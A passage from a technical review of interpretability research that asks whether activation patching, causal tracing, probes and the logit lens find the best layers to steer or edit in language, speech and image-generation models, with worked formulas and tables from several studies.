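In all four cases, steering worked best before the range where patching peaked, by as much as 19 layers. Elsewhere, Nadaf puts the best steering layers in general at 2 to 8. We would expect steering to work best earlier, given the length argument and the function-vector experiment. The patching experiment also compares two steered runs, so it mainly locates where the difference between two steering vectors takes effect. This study is therefore not evidence that patching finds the best steering layer.

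*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) used patching to choose the steering layer from the start. It tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on 100 sets of prompts. Each set had a good-news prompt, such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", a bad-news version with "rejected", and a neutral version about receiving an email. Venkatesh copied states from the good-news or bad-news run into the neutral run at each layer, then compared the probabilities of words such as "congratulations" with those of words such as "sorry". Copying from the good-news run had its largest effect at 53% to 66% of the model's depth, and copying from the bad-news run at 14% to 27%.

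For each kind of news, Venkatesh then computed a difference of means at the median of these peak layers and added the resulting direction to 50 unrelated neutral prompts. At a strength of 10, adding the good-news direction raised the score for 92% to 100% of the prompts, and subtracting it lowered the score for 70% to 84%.

This shows that patching can find a layer where steering works, but not that it finds the best one. Venkatesh patched every layer but reports steering results for each direction only at the layer that patching selected. Steering often works across a wide range of middle layers, so choosing the layer halfway through the model might have worked as well.

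Steering with the bad-news direction failed at its selected layer, moving the score strongly in the wrong direction in Llama-3.2-1B and having only a weak effect in the two Qwen models. Early layers may be poor places to steer this behavior, even if the model detects words such as "rejected" there. Another possible cause is the selection rule. Venkatesh defines the peak as the layer where patching changes the score most, but doesn't make clear whether a large fall counts as much as a large rise. Bad news should lower the score, so if the rule picked the largest rise, it would have selected layers where patching in bad news lowered the score least or even raised it. That would make the reversed steering effect in Llama less surprising. Steering with the bad-news direction at every layer would show whether the choice of layer was the problem.

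## Does localization find the best layers to edit in image models?

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing hardly predicts where to edit a fact in a language model. It worked better in an early version of Stable Diffusion, where edits succeeded at the layer that tracing selected and failed at eleven others. Some later image models did not show this pattern, and researchers turned to a more direct method, in which they give a few layers a different prompt and check whether the picture changes.

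### A single site in the text encoder

Besides its U-Net, Stable Diffusion has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) traced both in version 1.4 (called 1.5 in a follow-up paper). For a prompt such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh", they added noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh", restored one module at a time and used the CLIP score to measure how far the style returned. To decide what score counted as recovery, they had people judge pictures for ten prompts per attribute.

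In the U-Net, many modules could restore an attribute, especially on the upward path, and which modules did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention module restored style but not objects, colors or actions, while the cross-attention module at the bottleneck restored only actions. Most cross-attention modules restored nothing, even though the prompt enters the U-Net there. One likely reason is that restoring a single cross-attention module leaves all the others supplying the noisy prompt.

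A residual block, by contrast, carries the partly built picture. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the entire prompt with noise in every cross-attention module after the restored site, but restoring one residual block on the downward path still brought back the right object. Tracing had therefore found a block that the picture passes through, but that block's weights do not necessarily hold knowledge of the object.

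The result for the text encoder was much simpler. For all four kinds of attribute, only the first self-attention module, out of 24 modules in total, restored the picture, and only at the last token of the subject's name.

Basu, Zhao and colleagues then edited that module with their method, Diff-QuickFix. It changes the module's output matrix so that "Van Gogh" produces nearly the same output as a neutral word such as "painting". A formula gives the new weights directly, so the edit takes less than a second. To test whether the location mattered, they made the same edit in the self-attention modules of the other 11 blocks. None of those edits had the intended effect.

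This is good evidence that tracing found the right module, because the alternatives were the same size and received the same edit. It doesn't contradict the result in language models, where the test was whether tracing could tell one fact from another, because here tracing found the same module for every attribute. Editing as early as possible would also have meant choosing that module. Each token in this encoder can take in information from the tokens before it, so the more blocks run before an edit, the more later tokens may hold copies of the old name. That could explain why both restoring and editing failed in later blocks, but nobody has tested it.

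The edits worked well on the prompts they targeted. When the researchers updated outdated facts, such as who is president of the United States, the CLIP score for the old answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and the score for the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Scores for other concepts hardly changed. But a model edited to remove Van Gogh's style still imitated it when the prompt was "Starry night painting", which doesn't contain his name. After an edit that replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in scenes of Paris. The edits had only affected prompts that named the style or the tower, and the U-Net could still draw both.

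### Tracing fails in later models

*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tracing on newer models. The researchers found the single text-encoder site again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SDXL, which combines two CLIP text encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. In T5's encoder, each token can take in information from the tokens on both sides. The researchers concluded that the single site appears only when a model uses one CLIP encoder on its own.

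Tracing also revealed no obvious place to edit in the U-Nets of SDXL or DeepFloyd. In SDXL, about 5% of the modules could restore an attribute, and in DeepFloyd none had a strong effect.

### Changing the prompt at a few layers

The researchers' alternative, LocoGen, works only on the U-Net's cross-attention layers. Each of these layers receives its own copy of the encoded prompt, so LocoGen can give different layers different prompts.

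1. The researcher writes pairs of prompts, one with the attribute and one without it, such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh" and "A painting".
2. A window of m adjacent layers receives the prompt without the attribute, while all other layers receive the original.
3. The window slides through the network one layer at a time. At each position, the model generates pictures for all the pairs.
4. For styles and objects, the best window is the one whose pictures match the original prompt least, as measured by the CLIP score. For facts, it is the one whose pictures best match the new answer.
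5. The researcher repeats this for different values of m and keeps the smallest window that passes a chosen threshold.

Using only adjacent layers keeps the search manageable. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, so a window of five adjacent layers has 66 possible positions, whereas there are about 12 million ways to choose any five layers.

These are the first layers of the best windows, with the window size in brackets:

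| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 (2) | 6 (2) | 6 (2) |
| OpenJourney | 8 (2) | 6 (2) | 6 (2) |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 (3) | 8 (3) | 7 (3) |
| SDXL | 45 (3) | 15 (5) | 45 (3 or 5) |

For facts in SDXL, the paper gives both window sizes. OpenJourney resembles Stable Diffusion 1.5 but was further trained on pictures from Midjourney, a commercial image generator. The sites are the same in both models, which suggests that this kind of training does not move them. If SDXL's layers are numbered from the downward path to the upward path, as in the paper's lists for the other models, layer 45 is in up.0.1, the block that Surkov and colleagues linked to style in SDXL Turbo.

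In DeepFloyd, the best window of layers to edit depended on the prompt. It began at layer 12 for Van Gogh, 16 for Monet, 6 for the British monarch, and 12 for the US president, so a researcher would have to search again for each concept.

To check the results, five people compared 132 pairs of pictures made with and without the prompt change. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues report that the change succeeded in 92.6% of ratings, but they count any rating above 1 as a success, on a scale from 1 (no change) to 5. Ratings of 4 or 5 were more common for facts (87%) and objects (62%) than for styles (38%), so many styles were weaker but still present.

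### Direct and indirect effects

Causal tracing measures an indirect effect by restoring one module in a corrupted run and checking whether the lost attribute returns. LocoGen instead tries to remove the attribute from an otherwise intact run. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues call this a direct effect, although later layers still respond to the change.

The two methods can disagree even if both work correctly. Suppose that two layers pass on Van Gogh's style:

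| How the layers combine | Restoring one layer in a damaged run | Changing the prompt at one layer in an intact run |
|---|---|---|
| Either layer is enough | The style returns | The style remains |
| Both layers are necessary | The style stays missing | The style disappears |

In the first case, tracing identifies both layers, but LocoGen needs a window that covers the two. In the second case, tracing one layer at a time finds nothing, but LocoGen succeeds with a single layer. This may be why LocoGen found small windows of cross-attention layers where tracing had found almost nothing. LocoGen is also closer to an editor's goal of removing something from a working model.

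### Making the prompt change permanent

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues used the sites for a weight edit called LocoEdit. It changes the matrices that produce the keys and values in the chosen layers. Let X_orig contain the vectors for the last token of the subject in prompts with the attribute, one per row, and let X_target contain the corresponding vectors for prompts without it. For each matrix W, the edit finds a new matrix W′ that minimizes

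‖X_orig·W′ − X_target·W‖² + λ·‖W′ − W‖²

The first term makes "Van Gogh" produce the keys and values of a neutral word. The second keeps the new matrix close to the old one. The solution is

W′ = (X_origᵀX_orig + λI)⁻¹ · (X_origᵀX_target·W + λW)

With one pair of prompts, an original vector of length 1 and the paper's λ of 0.01, the edit moves the output 99% of the way to the target.

LocoEdit thus makes permanent the change that LocoGen made during a single run. Its success at the layers LocoGen found is unsurprising, because the search had already shown that changing the input to these layers removes the attribute. A successful edit at a layer found by causal tracing is more informative, because restoring an activation in a damaged run is quite different from editing the weights of an intact model.

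The edits worked in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, OpenJourney and SDXL. For styles, the CLIP score fell most in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney, and less in the other two. Edits to facts worked about equally well in all four models. The edits did little damage to unrelated pictures. On 320 everyday prompts, the average CLIP score was 30.04 before editing, 29.99 after removing a style and 29.40 after changing an object. After the same edits with Diff-QuickFix, the scores were 29.61 and 29.32.

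In DeepFloyd, the same edit produced meaningless pictures, even though changing the prompt at those layers had worked. The researchers suggest that the T5 encoder spreads information about the subject over later tokens, while LocoEdit maps only the subject's last token. If so, an edit at well-chosen layers also has to reach all the tokens that carry the attribute.

### A retest on newer models

In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) tested LocoEdit on two diffusion transformers, SD3.5 and Flux, and on Infinity, which generates pictures piece by piece at increasing resolution. LocoGen doesn't work on SD3.5 and Flux because their text vectors change from block to block, so the researchers chose which layers to edit by setting three consecutive layers at a time to zero.

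They compared LocoEdit with UCE, a similar edit that changes weights throughout the network. Their main score is the share of pictures in which a vision model no longer recognizes the target. But the unedited models also fail to produce a recognizable target in some pictures, especially when the target is a style. The column for no edit comes from subtracting each model's normal recognition rate from 100%:

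| Model and target | No edit | LocoEdit | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5, styles | 38% | 41% | 62% |
| SD3.5, objects | 6% | 38% | 84% |
| Flux, styles | 68% | 66% | 67% |
| Flux, objects | 5% | 36% | 87% |
| Infinity-2B, styles | 61% | 81% | 69% |
| Infinity-2B, objects | 4% | 86% | 72% |
| Infinity-8B, styles | 37% | 80% | 77% |
| Infinity-8B, objects | 4% | 89% | 75% |

Neither method removed styles at all in Flux by this measure. LocoEdit's 66% is not even a partial success when compared with the first column. LocoEdit also had almost no effect on styles in SD3.5.

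When removing objects from SD3.5 and Flux, LocoEdit did less damage to other objects than UCE. The vision model still recognized them in 86% and 91% of pictures, respectively, compared with 82% for UCE in both models. But LocoEdit also removed far fewer of the targets, so the lower damage may reflect a weaker edit. In Infinity, LocoEdit removed more of the targets than UCE. It preserved other objects about as well as UCE when the target was an object, but less well when the target was a style.

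These results show no consistent advantage for editing a few chosen layers. They don't isolate the effect of location, though, because LocoEdit and UCE also differ in other ways.

### Reading the site from attention

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, developed a method for diffusion transformers that needs no intervention to choose the blocks. It measures how much each text token adds to each image token through attention. For image token i and text token j, the contribution in one block is

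c_ij = ‖ Σ_h a_ij^h · v_j^h · W_O^h ‖

Here a_ij^h is the attention weight in head h, v_j^h is the text token's value vector, and W_O^h is the head's output matrix. A token can receive a lot of attention and still contribute little because its value vector is short or because the heads' outputs cancel out. The researchers average the contribution of a name such as "Albert Einstein" over all image tokens and many pictures, then select the K blocks with the highest scores, which need not be adjacent.

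They test the selection by giving the chosen blocks a neutral version of the prompt, such as "a person walking in the street", while the rest receive the original. Unlike LocoGen, this tests a prediction, because the score is computed from ordinary runs before the intervention.

The number of blocks required varied widely. In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, changing the prompt in four was enough to remove the style of about 80% of artists. Picasso's style typically took six to eight, and Van Gogh's about twelve. In Flux, two of the 57 blocks had a noticeable effect on copyrighted characters, while knowledge about animals was spread over many more. In SANA, most kinds of knowledge were concentrated in a narrow set of blocks.

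Zarei and colleagues also suggest that abstract styles require fewer blocks than detailed ones. They asked GPT-4o whether groups of artists matched known traits of the artists' work, so this is more a hypothesis than a measured result.

### Training only the chosen blocks

Zarei and colleagues then used the blocks to fine-tune PixArt-α. The first task was personalization, in which a model learns to draw a particular subject, such as someone's dog, from a few photos. They located the blocks for the general class, "dog", and trained nine of the model's 28. Compared with training every block, this made the model better at following new prompts, such as one for the dog in origami style. It also did less damage to the model's pictures of other breeds and to general image quality.

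The second task was to unlearn the styles of 30 artists, one at a time, by training only five blocks. After 200 training steps, this removed the target style about as well as full fine-tuning did, with less damage to related concepts and general quality. Training was 15% to 20% faster and used about 30% less memory. The paper shows the scores for the target and for unrelated prompts only in graphs, so the size of the advantage is hard to state exactly.

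Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning Diffusion Transformers via Dynamic Patch Sampling and Block Skipping*, used localization to choose which blocks to train for personalization. They trained small added matrices, called LoRA, in every block of Flux, then stopped the image tokens from attending to the text in 14 consecutive blocks at a time. The personalized subject disappeared when they did this in the middle of the network, but almost nothing changed when they did it near either end. They therefore trained a new version in the middle blocks only and skipped blocks at both ends.

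Subject similarity, measured with the image-recognition network DINO, shows how well the pictures reproduce the subject:

| Method | Blocks skipped | Flux: subject similarity | Flux: CLIP match to prompt | SANA: subject similarity | SANA: CLIP match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA in all blocks | None | 0.732 | 0.317 | 0.737 | 0.325 |
| Park and colleagues | 30% | 0.719 | 0.320 | 0.739 | 0.324 |
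| Park and colleagues | 50% | 0.696 | 0.318 | 0.728 | 0.318 |
| HollowedNet | 30% | 0.490 | 0.309 | 0.721 | 0.315 |
| HollowedNet | 50% | 0.444 | 0.309 | 0.630 | 0.306 |

Training the chosen half of the blocks preserved most of the effect. HollowedNet, a method designed for U-Nets, did far worse in Flux when it skipped the same number of blocks. But the two methods also differ in training resolution and in how they replace the skipped blocks, so the gap does not measure how much choosing the right blocks helps.

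Konovalova and colleagues found that steering worked best in Flux's first few blocks, which is compatible with the importance of the middle blocks. They changed the text stream, and such a change persists into the middle blocks, where image tokens can still attend to it. Blocking attention, by contrast, affects only the blocks where it is applied.

### Would other layers have worked as well?

Fine-tuning five blocks could do less damage than fine-tuning 28 simply because it changes fewer weights, and five random blocks would have the same advantage. Showing that localization helps requires comparing the chosen blocks with other sets of the same size, which Zarei and colleagues did not do for fine-tuning.

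They did compare sets of equal size for the prompt change. In PixArt-α, they tried every run of six consecutive blocks, including those that wrap around from the last block to the first, and compared the best run with the six blocks that their attention score selected:

| Blocks | Drop in CLIP score | Drop in style similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 28 runs | 0.0232 | 0.0812 |
| Selected by attention score | 0.0194 | 0.0700 |

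The selected blocks achieved about 85% of the best run's effect with roughly 1/28 of the computation. This is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out the average run. The attention score would add very little if a typical run achieved 80% of the best effect, but it would be very useful if a typical run achieved only 20%.

LocoGen has a similar gap. Its search tests the temporary prompt change at every window, but Basu, Rezaei and colleagues made permanent edits only at the windows it selected. They found that these edits worked better than editing all layers for some objects and facts, but the evidence consists of example pictures. Editing at the other windows would take little extra work. Kumar and colleagues measured about half a second per LocoEdit edit in SD3.5 and Flux, so most of the time would go to generating the pictures.

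Such a test would also have to measure damage, because LocoGen selects the window whose pictures match the original prompt least. A window that ruins the whole picture could win. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* shows how serious this problem can be. In that study, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) removed concepts from text-to-video models by subtracting sparse-autoencoder features at one layer of the text encoder. These are some of their results for nudity in the model Wan2.2-5B, where consistency measures how well the video still matches the prompt:

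| Layer | Frames with nudity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 67.3% | 23.1 |
| 6 | 1.9% | 10.2 |
| 14 | 1.5% | 7.4 |
| 18 | 32.9% | 19.3 |
| 20 | 13.4% | 16.5 |
| 22 | 28.0% | 18.5 |

Choosing a layer by removal alone would select layer 14, which has the lowest consistency of the layers shown. Layer 6 removes almost as much nudity with less damage, and layer 20 preserves much more of the video but removes less. The individual figures are somewhat uncertain, because the paper lists 10.9% for layer 18 in another experiment. Using a different strength at each layer might also change the ranking.

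Researchers still have no agreed way to choose which layers to edit. *Concept Acupuncturist*, a 2026 paper on removing concepts from diffusion models, describes the choice of localization method as largely empirical. To measure how much each method helps, researchers could compare the blocks it selects with random sets of blocks, editing both to remove the concept to the same degree and measuring the damage on the same unrelated prompts.

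## Is the layer where a concept is easiest to read the best layer to steer?

Activation patching and LocoGen change something inside a network and record the effect on the output. A linear probe doesn't intervene in the network, so its accuracy at a layer shows only how easily a linear classifier can read a concept there. Because probes take little computation, people often steer at the layer where the probe is most accurate as a shortcut. Bigelow and colleagues chose layer 9 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way, because probes for all the domains they studied were close to their best there. But steering at a single layer with the probe's weights failed, as described earlier.

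The layer where a concept is easiest to read may not be the best layer to steer. A probe can pick up information that later blocks don't use, and a concept can be clearest at a layer so late that the model has little computation left to respond to a change.

### Emotions in three multimodal models

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the layer where a concept is easiest to read is also the best one to steer, using three models that accept text, sound and images. They collected 375 samples that expressed anger, calm, fear, joy or sadness. To measure readability, they trained probes on sound or images at each layer and tested them on text. They then steered each layer toward an emotion and had a separate classifier judge how much more of that emotion appeared in the model's answers. They scaled every push to the same fraction of the activation's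 length, so no layer was pushed harder than another relative to its activations.

| Model | Layers | Most readable layer | Best layer to steer | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

(The relative depths in brackets divide by the index of the last layer, so the last layer has a depth of 1.)

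The layer where a concept was easiest to read and the layer where steering worked best were seven to ten layers apart in every model. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to count either a gap of at least five layers or a correlation below 0.30 as a dissociation. The gaps were large enough to count, but the correlations were not below 0.30, and more readable layers tended to be somewhat better to steer.

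Three models are weak evidence for the claim that the band from 0.48 to 0.74 is an architectural invariant. Three layers picked at random would fall within a band that narrow about one time in six. The full sweep of Qwen is better evidence. Steering had almost no effect in the first six layers or the last three, and it worked best at layers 17 to 20 for all three emotions tested. MiniCPM is the weakest case, because steering four of its layers at once raised the probability of joy by only 0.022, with an interval that includes zero. Its best single layer may just be the highest point of a noisy curve.

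The paper's most striking figure is that steering worked 26 times better in the middle-to-late layers than at the most readable layer. It comes from these results for joy in Qwen:

| Layers steered | Rise in the probability of joy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 |
| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 |

The factor of 26 compares the last row with the first, which differ in both the position and the number of layers steered. Moving from layer 27 to layer 18 adds 0.131. Steering three more layers, each at full strength, adds another 0.397, or three quarters of the total difference. Wang and colleagues argue that position matters most, since layer 18 alone had seven times the effect of layer 27. But the interval for layer 18 includes zero, and the ratio is unreliable because its denominator, 0.021, is so uncertain. In the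 larger sweep, layer 18 gave a rise of 0.194. It is safer to conclude that steering at the last layer had no more effect than a random direction, which gave 0.019, and that layer 18 was probably better.

The seven-layer gap in Qwen is also a smaller problem for the shortcut than it seems. At layer 20, the best layer to steer, the probe had already reached 95% of its peak accuracy, so someone who chose the first layer with near-peak accuracy would have chosen layer 20. The probes were also unusual, because researchers who steer a model's text normally train and test their probes on text.

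### Readability times remaining computation

To explain why steering peaks where it does, Wang and colleagues propose that a good layer needs two things. The concept must already be readable, and enough layers must remain to act on the change:

steer(l) ∝ max(0, probe(l) − θ) · max(0, l_max − l − τ)

Here probe(l) is the probe's accuracy at layer l, l_max is the index of the last layer, and θ and τ are thresholds. With invented accuracies for a 28-layer model, θ = 0.4 and τ = 0, the formula gives:

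| Layer | Probe accuracy | Accuracy above θ | Layers left | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 27 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |

Layer 15 wins, although the probe is most accurate at layer 27.

The researchers used the logit lens to support this account. In Qwen, the word for the target emotion first entered the 50 highest-scoring tokens at about layer 23, a few layers after the one where steering worked best. They infer that steering works after the model has represented the emotion but before it has selected a word.

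The formula is hard to test because Wang and colleagues fitted both thresholds separately to each model. It gave the right layer for Qwen and missed by one layer for Phi-4. For MiniCPM it gave layer 10, nine layers before the measured peak, even with thresholds fitted to that model. They suggest that each model may also have a minimum depth below which steering has no effect, but this mostly restates the miss. If MiniCPM's peak is noise, however, the miss is only weak evidence against the formula.

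### Probe accuracy can stay flat while steering fails

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, swept ten depths in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, all trained to follow instructions. They measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the best false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after "Overall, the experience was". These are some of the results for Llama, steered with a difference of means:

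| Layer (of 32) | Truthfulness: AUROC | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: AUROC | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

Between layers 10 and 28, a probe's AUROC for truthfulness hardly changes, while the steering effect falls by a factor of about 40. This drop can't be inferred from the AUROC, because a probe can still detect whether a statement is true many layers after steering has stopped changing the model's choice of answer.

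In these models, steering at the layer with the highest AUROC still achieved between 68% and 94% of the largest effect in the sweep for all six combinations of model and concept. The probes were most accurate near the middle layers, where steering also worked fairly well. But AUROC varied so little between layers that small differences in the data could make a distant layer the most accurate.

The comparison between layers is approximate because Sadeghi and Becker measured each effect at a fixed KL divergence on neutral text but set that limit separately for each layer. For truthfulness in Llama, the limit rose from 0.0004 at layer 4 to 0.0062 at layer 28. Steering at late layers was therefore allowed larger side effects and still failed to change truthfulness. If the limits rose in the same way for sentiment, the table somewhat exaggerates the advantage of late layers for steering sentiment.

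### The best direction differs too

Sadeghi and Becker's main question was whether the best probe at a layer is also the best steering vector at that layer. They compared a range of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the two groups' mean activations and Σ describes how much the activations vary within each group. When λ is small, the formula favors directions with little variation within the groups, which makes for a good classifier. When λ is very large, w_λ is simply the difference of means.

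Suppose, with invented numbers, that happy and sad texts differ on average by (3, 1), and that within each group the first number has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. With λ = 0, the probe's direction is (3/9, 1/1), or about (0.33, 1). It gives more weight to the second number because that number is less noisy, so steering with it would mostly change the number that differs less between the groups. With λ = 7, the direction is parallel to (3, 2), and with a huge λ it is nearly parallel to (3, 1).

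At the main layer of each model, about 44% of the way through, probing worked best with a fairly small λ, while steering worked best with a λ at least several times larger. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did at the same KL divergence. In Gemma, the difference of means classified truthfulness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.60, but steering with it worked.

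In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the difference of means than the best probing directions were. In 55 of them, the two ranges did not overlap.

In the main experiment, the best probe for sentiment steered about as well as the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this exception largely to their use of different texts for probing and steering.

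Failing to steer with probe weights therefore doesn't show that the layer is bad for steering. This fits the experiment by Bigelow and colleagues, in which probe weights failed at a single layer but a difference of means worked.

### Speech recognition

In the studies so far, the steering score depended on the same concept that the probe read. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, set a harder test. Speech recognition models make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. The researchers trained probes to read a speaker's sex, age or accent from each layer of three such models, then pushed the activations of the group with more errors toward those of the group with fewer to see whether the transcripts improved.

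A layer's probe accuracy can predict the benefit of steering there well in one model and not at all in another. For age in HuBERT, the rank correlation between the two was 0.64, and the probe was most accurate at layer 13, next to the best layer for steering, 12. For sex in Whisper, the correlation was 0.004, and the probe was most accurate at layer 9, while steering helped most at layer 23.

The two cases also differ in how much steering could achieve. Whisper's error rates differed by only 0.76 percentage points between men and women, while HuBERT's differed by 9.87 between teenagers and people in their forties. If no layer can help much, chance can change the ranking of layers and pull the correlation toward zero. The benefits were small everywhere, and in 22 follow-up tests, most chosen because earlier runs looked promising, the error rate never fell by more than 0.7 points.

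Steering can change a probe's reading without improving the model's output. Bourrel and colleagues steered recordings of men toward the female class at layer 4 of a third model, Wav2Vec2, using a direction taken from a probe's weights. The share that the next layer's probe classified as female rose from 8% to nearly 100%, but the transcripts got slightly worse. By the last layer, the change in the probe's reading had almost disappeared.

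### Reading with the model's own output layer

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no trained probe. It applies the model's final normalization and output matrix directly to an intermediate state. In the linear approximation from earlier, this is the same as replacing J with the identity matrix.

Billa turned the lens into a score for each layer:

A_lin(l) = (1/N) · Σ 1[argmax(W_U · LN(h_l)) = t]

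The sum runs over N prompts, t is the correct next token for each prompt, and the bracket is 1 if the lens ranks t first and 0 otherwise. If the lens ranks the correct token first for 300 of 500 prompts, A_lin is 0.6.

In Gemma-2-2B, the score was zero up to layer 15 for all five families of completions and then rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. A more flexible reader found the answers much earlier. Billa trained a small nonlinear network to adjust the state before the output matrix, and for sequences such as the days of the week it recovered 91% of the answers at layer 5. Comparing the two readers gives three regimes:

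| Trained network | Logit lens | Billa's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The state does not yet contain the concept, and no steering method will work |
| Succeeds | Fails | A difference of means will fail, but a more complex method might work |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | A difference of means will work |

Billa then steered toward one chosen answer per family, such as "9" for arithmetic, and measured how much that answer's probability rose. Across the 26 layers, the rank correlation between A_lin and this rise ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the family.

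However, both quantities increase with depth, so they would be correlated even if the lens provided no information beyond the layer number. With all families pooled, the correlation was 0.78. Controlling for layer number gave 0.51, but this is a different kind of correlation, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. For geography alone, the correlation after this control was 0.37, which was not statistically significant. The control removes only a straight-line effect of depth. The lens detects nothing in most of the network's layers and then improves abruptly, so any other quantity that rises late would still correlate with its readings.

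A comparison with simple rules is more informative. These are the rises in the probability of the chosen answer at the layer that each rule selects:

| Family | Best of all layers | Highest A_lin | Always layer 24 | Most accurate linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word transformation | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not reported |
| Analogy | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not reported |
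| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The lens found the best layer or one almost as good every time. But always steering at the second-to-last layer did equally well in three families and achieved 92% and 79% of the best effect in the other two. For these tasks, the lens is therefore mostly useful for showing that late layers are the ones to steer. The rule also has to exclude the last layer, because for geography A_lin was highest there but steering had almost no effect.

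Linear probes failed to identify a good layer to steer because they were more than 93% accurate at every layer, which made the choice of the most accurate one nearly arbitrary. A state with 2,304 dimensions gives a probe many ways to separate two groups, and most of them need not affect the output. The lens is restricted to the model's own readout.

This also explains why the lens works best in late layers. When few blocks remain, a steering vector v changes the token scores by roughly W_U·v, and the lens uses the same matrix to decode states. Billa also tried a tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer to make early states easier to read. It was better at detecting when an answer first appeared but worse at choosing where to steer. For analogies, steering at the layer chosen with it gave only 8% of the best effect.

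The lens score, A_lin, can help predict whether steering will work at all. Across 24 pairs of opposites or categories, such as Europe and Asia, the highest A_lin at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that scored close to zero on both measures. Among concepts with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two smaller models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the others.

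A_lin requires a single correct next token, which rules out most of the behaviors that people want to steer, such as honesty or tone. Billa suggests scoring each generated token or a set of suitable words, but has not tested these extensions systematically. For refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, he instead measured how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts. Across the eight layers he steered, this separation had a correlation of 0.95 with the effect of steering. Here a linear reading of the state did predict where steering worked, although the separation and the steering effect again both rose with depth.

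### Function vectors that the lens cannot read

Nadaf expected the logit lens to explain why steering with function vectors sometimes fails, but found cases where steering worked even though the lens could not read the answer. He compared the two methods in 72 combinations of task and model. He counted steering as successful if more than 10% of the answers were correct, and the lens as successful if, at some layer, the correct token was among its top ten for more than 10% of prompts.

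| Result | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Both succeeded | 58 |
| Only steering succeeded | 10 |
| Only the lens succeeded | 3 |
| Both failed | 1 |

In the most extreme case involving facts, steering the base version of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 4 made it name the right capital 88% of the time, even though without steering the right capital appeared in the lens's top ten for at most 5.6% of prompts.

The toy block that converts one number into another shows how this can happen. Before that block, the lens would show no effect from a push of (1, 0), although the block then turns the push into a higher score. Nadaf's vectors seem to work similarly. When he applied the output matrix to the vectors themselves, the top 50 tokens were mostly word fragments, even for tasks where steering was more than 90% accurate.

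But some of the ten cases may be artifacts. At the last layer, the lens reading is the model's own prediction. A reading of 5.6% there would mean the right capital is almost never among Llama's ten most likely next tokens. Yet in Billa's test of the same model, the lens ranked the correct answer first for 68% of geography prompts, which included questions about capitals, continents and languages.

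The scoring may explain the difference. Nadaf's lens test checked only the first token of the answer, while steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few tokens. For the task of naming a word's first letter, the test checked for the bare letter, but models often produce a different token that includes a space before the letter. The test may therefore have missed answers that the model was about to produce.

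Nadaf also trained a nonlinear network to find the answers, and it recovered information in five of the ten cases. A control with shuffled labels was essential. On the task of naming an object's color, the network had the right color in its top ten for more than 80% of prompts in every model, but it did at least as well with shuffled labels. There are so few common colors that a list of ten usually includes the right one. If the five failures reflect a real absence of information, they contradict Billa's first regime, in which no steering method can work, because a vector built from examples can supply information that the unsteered state lacks.

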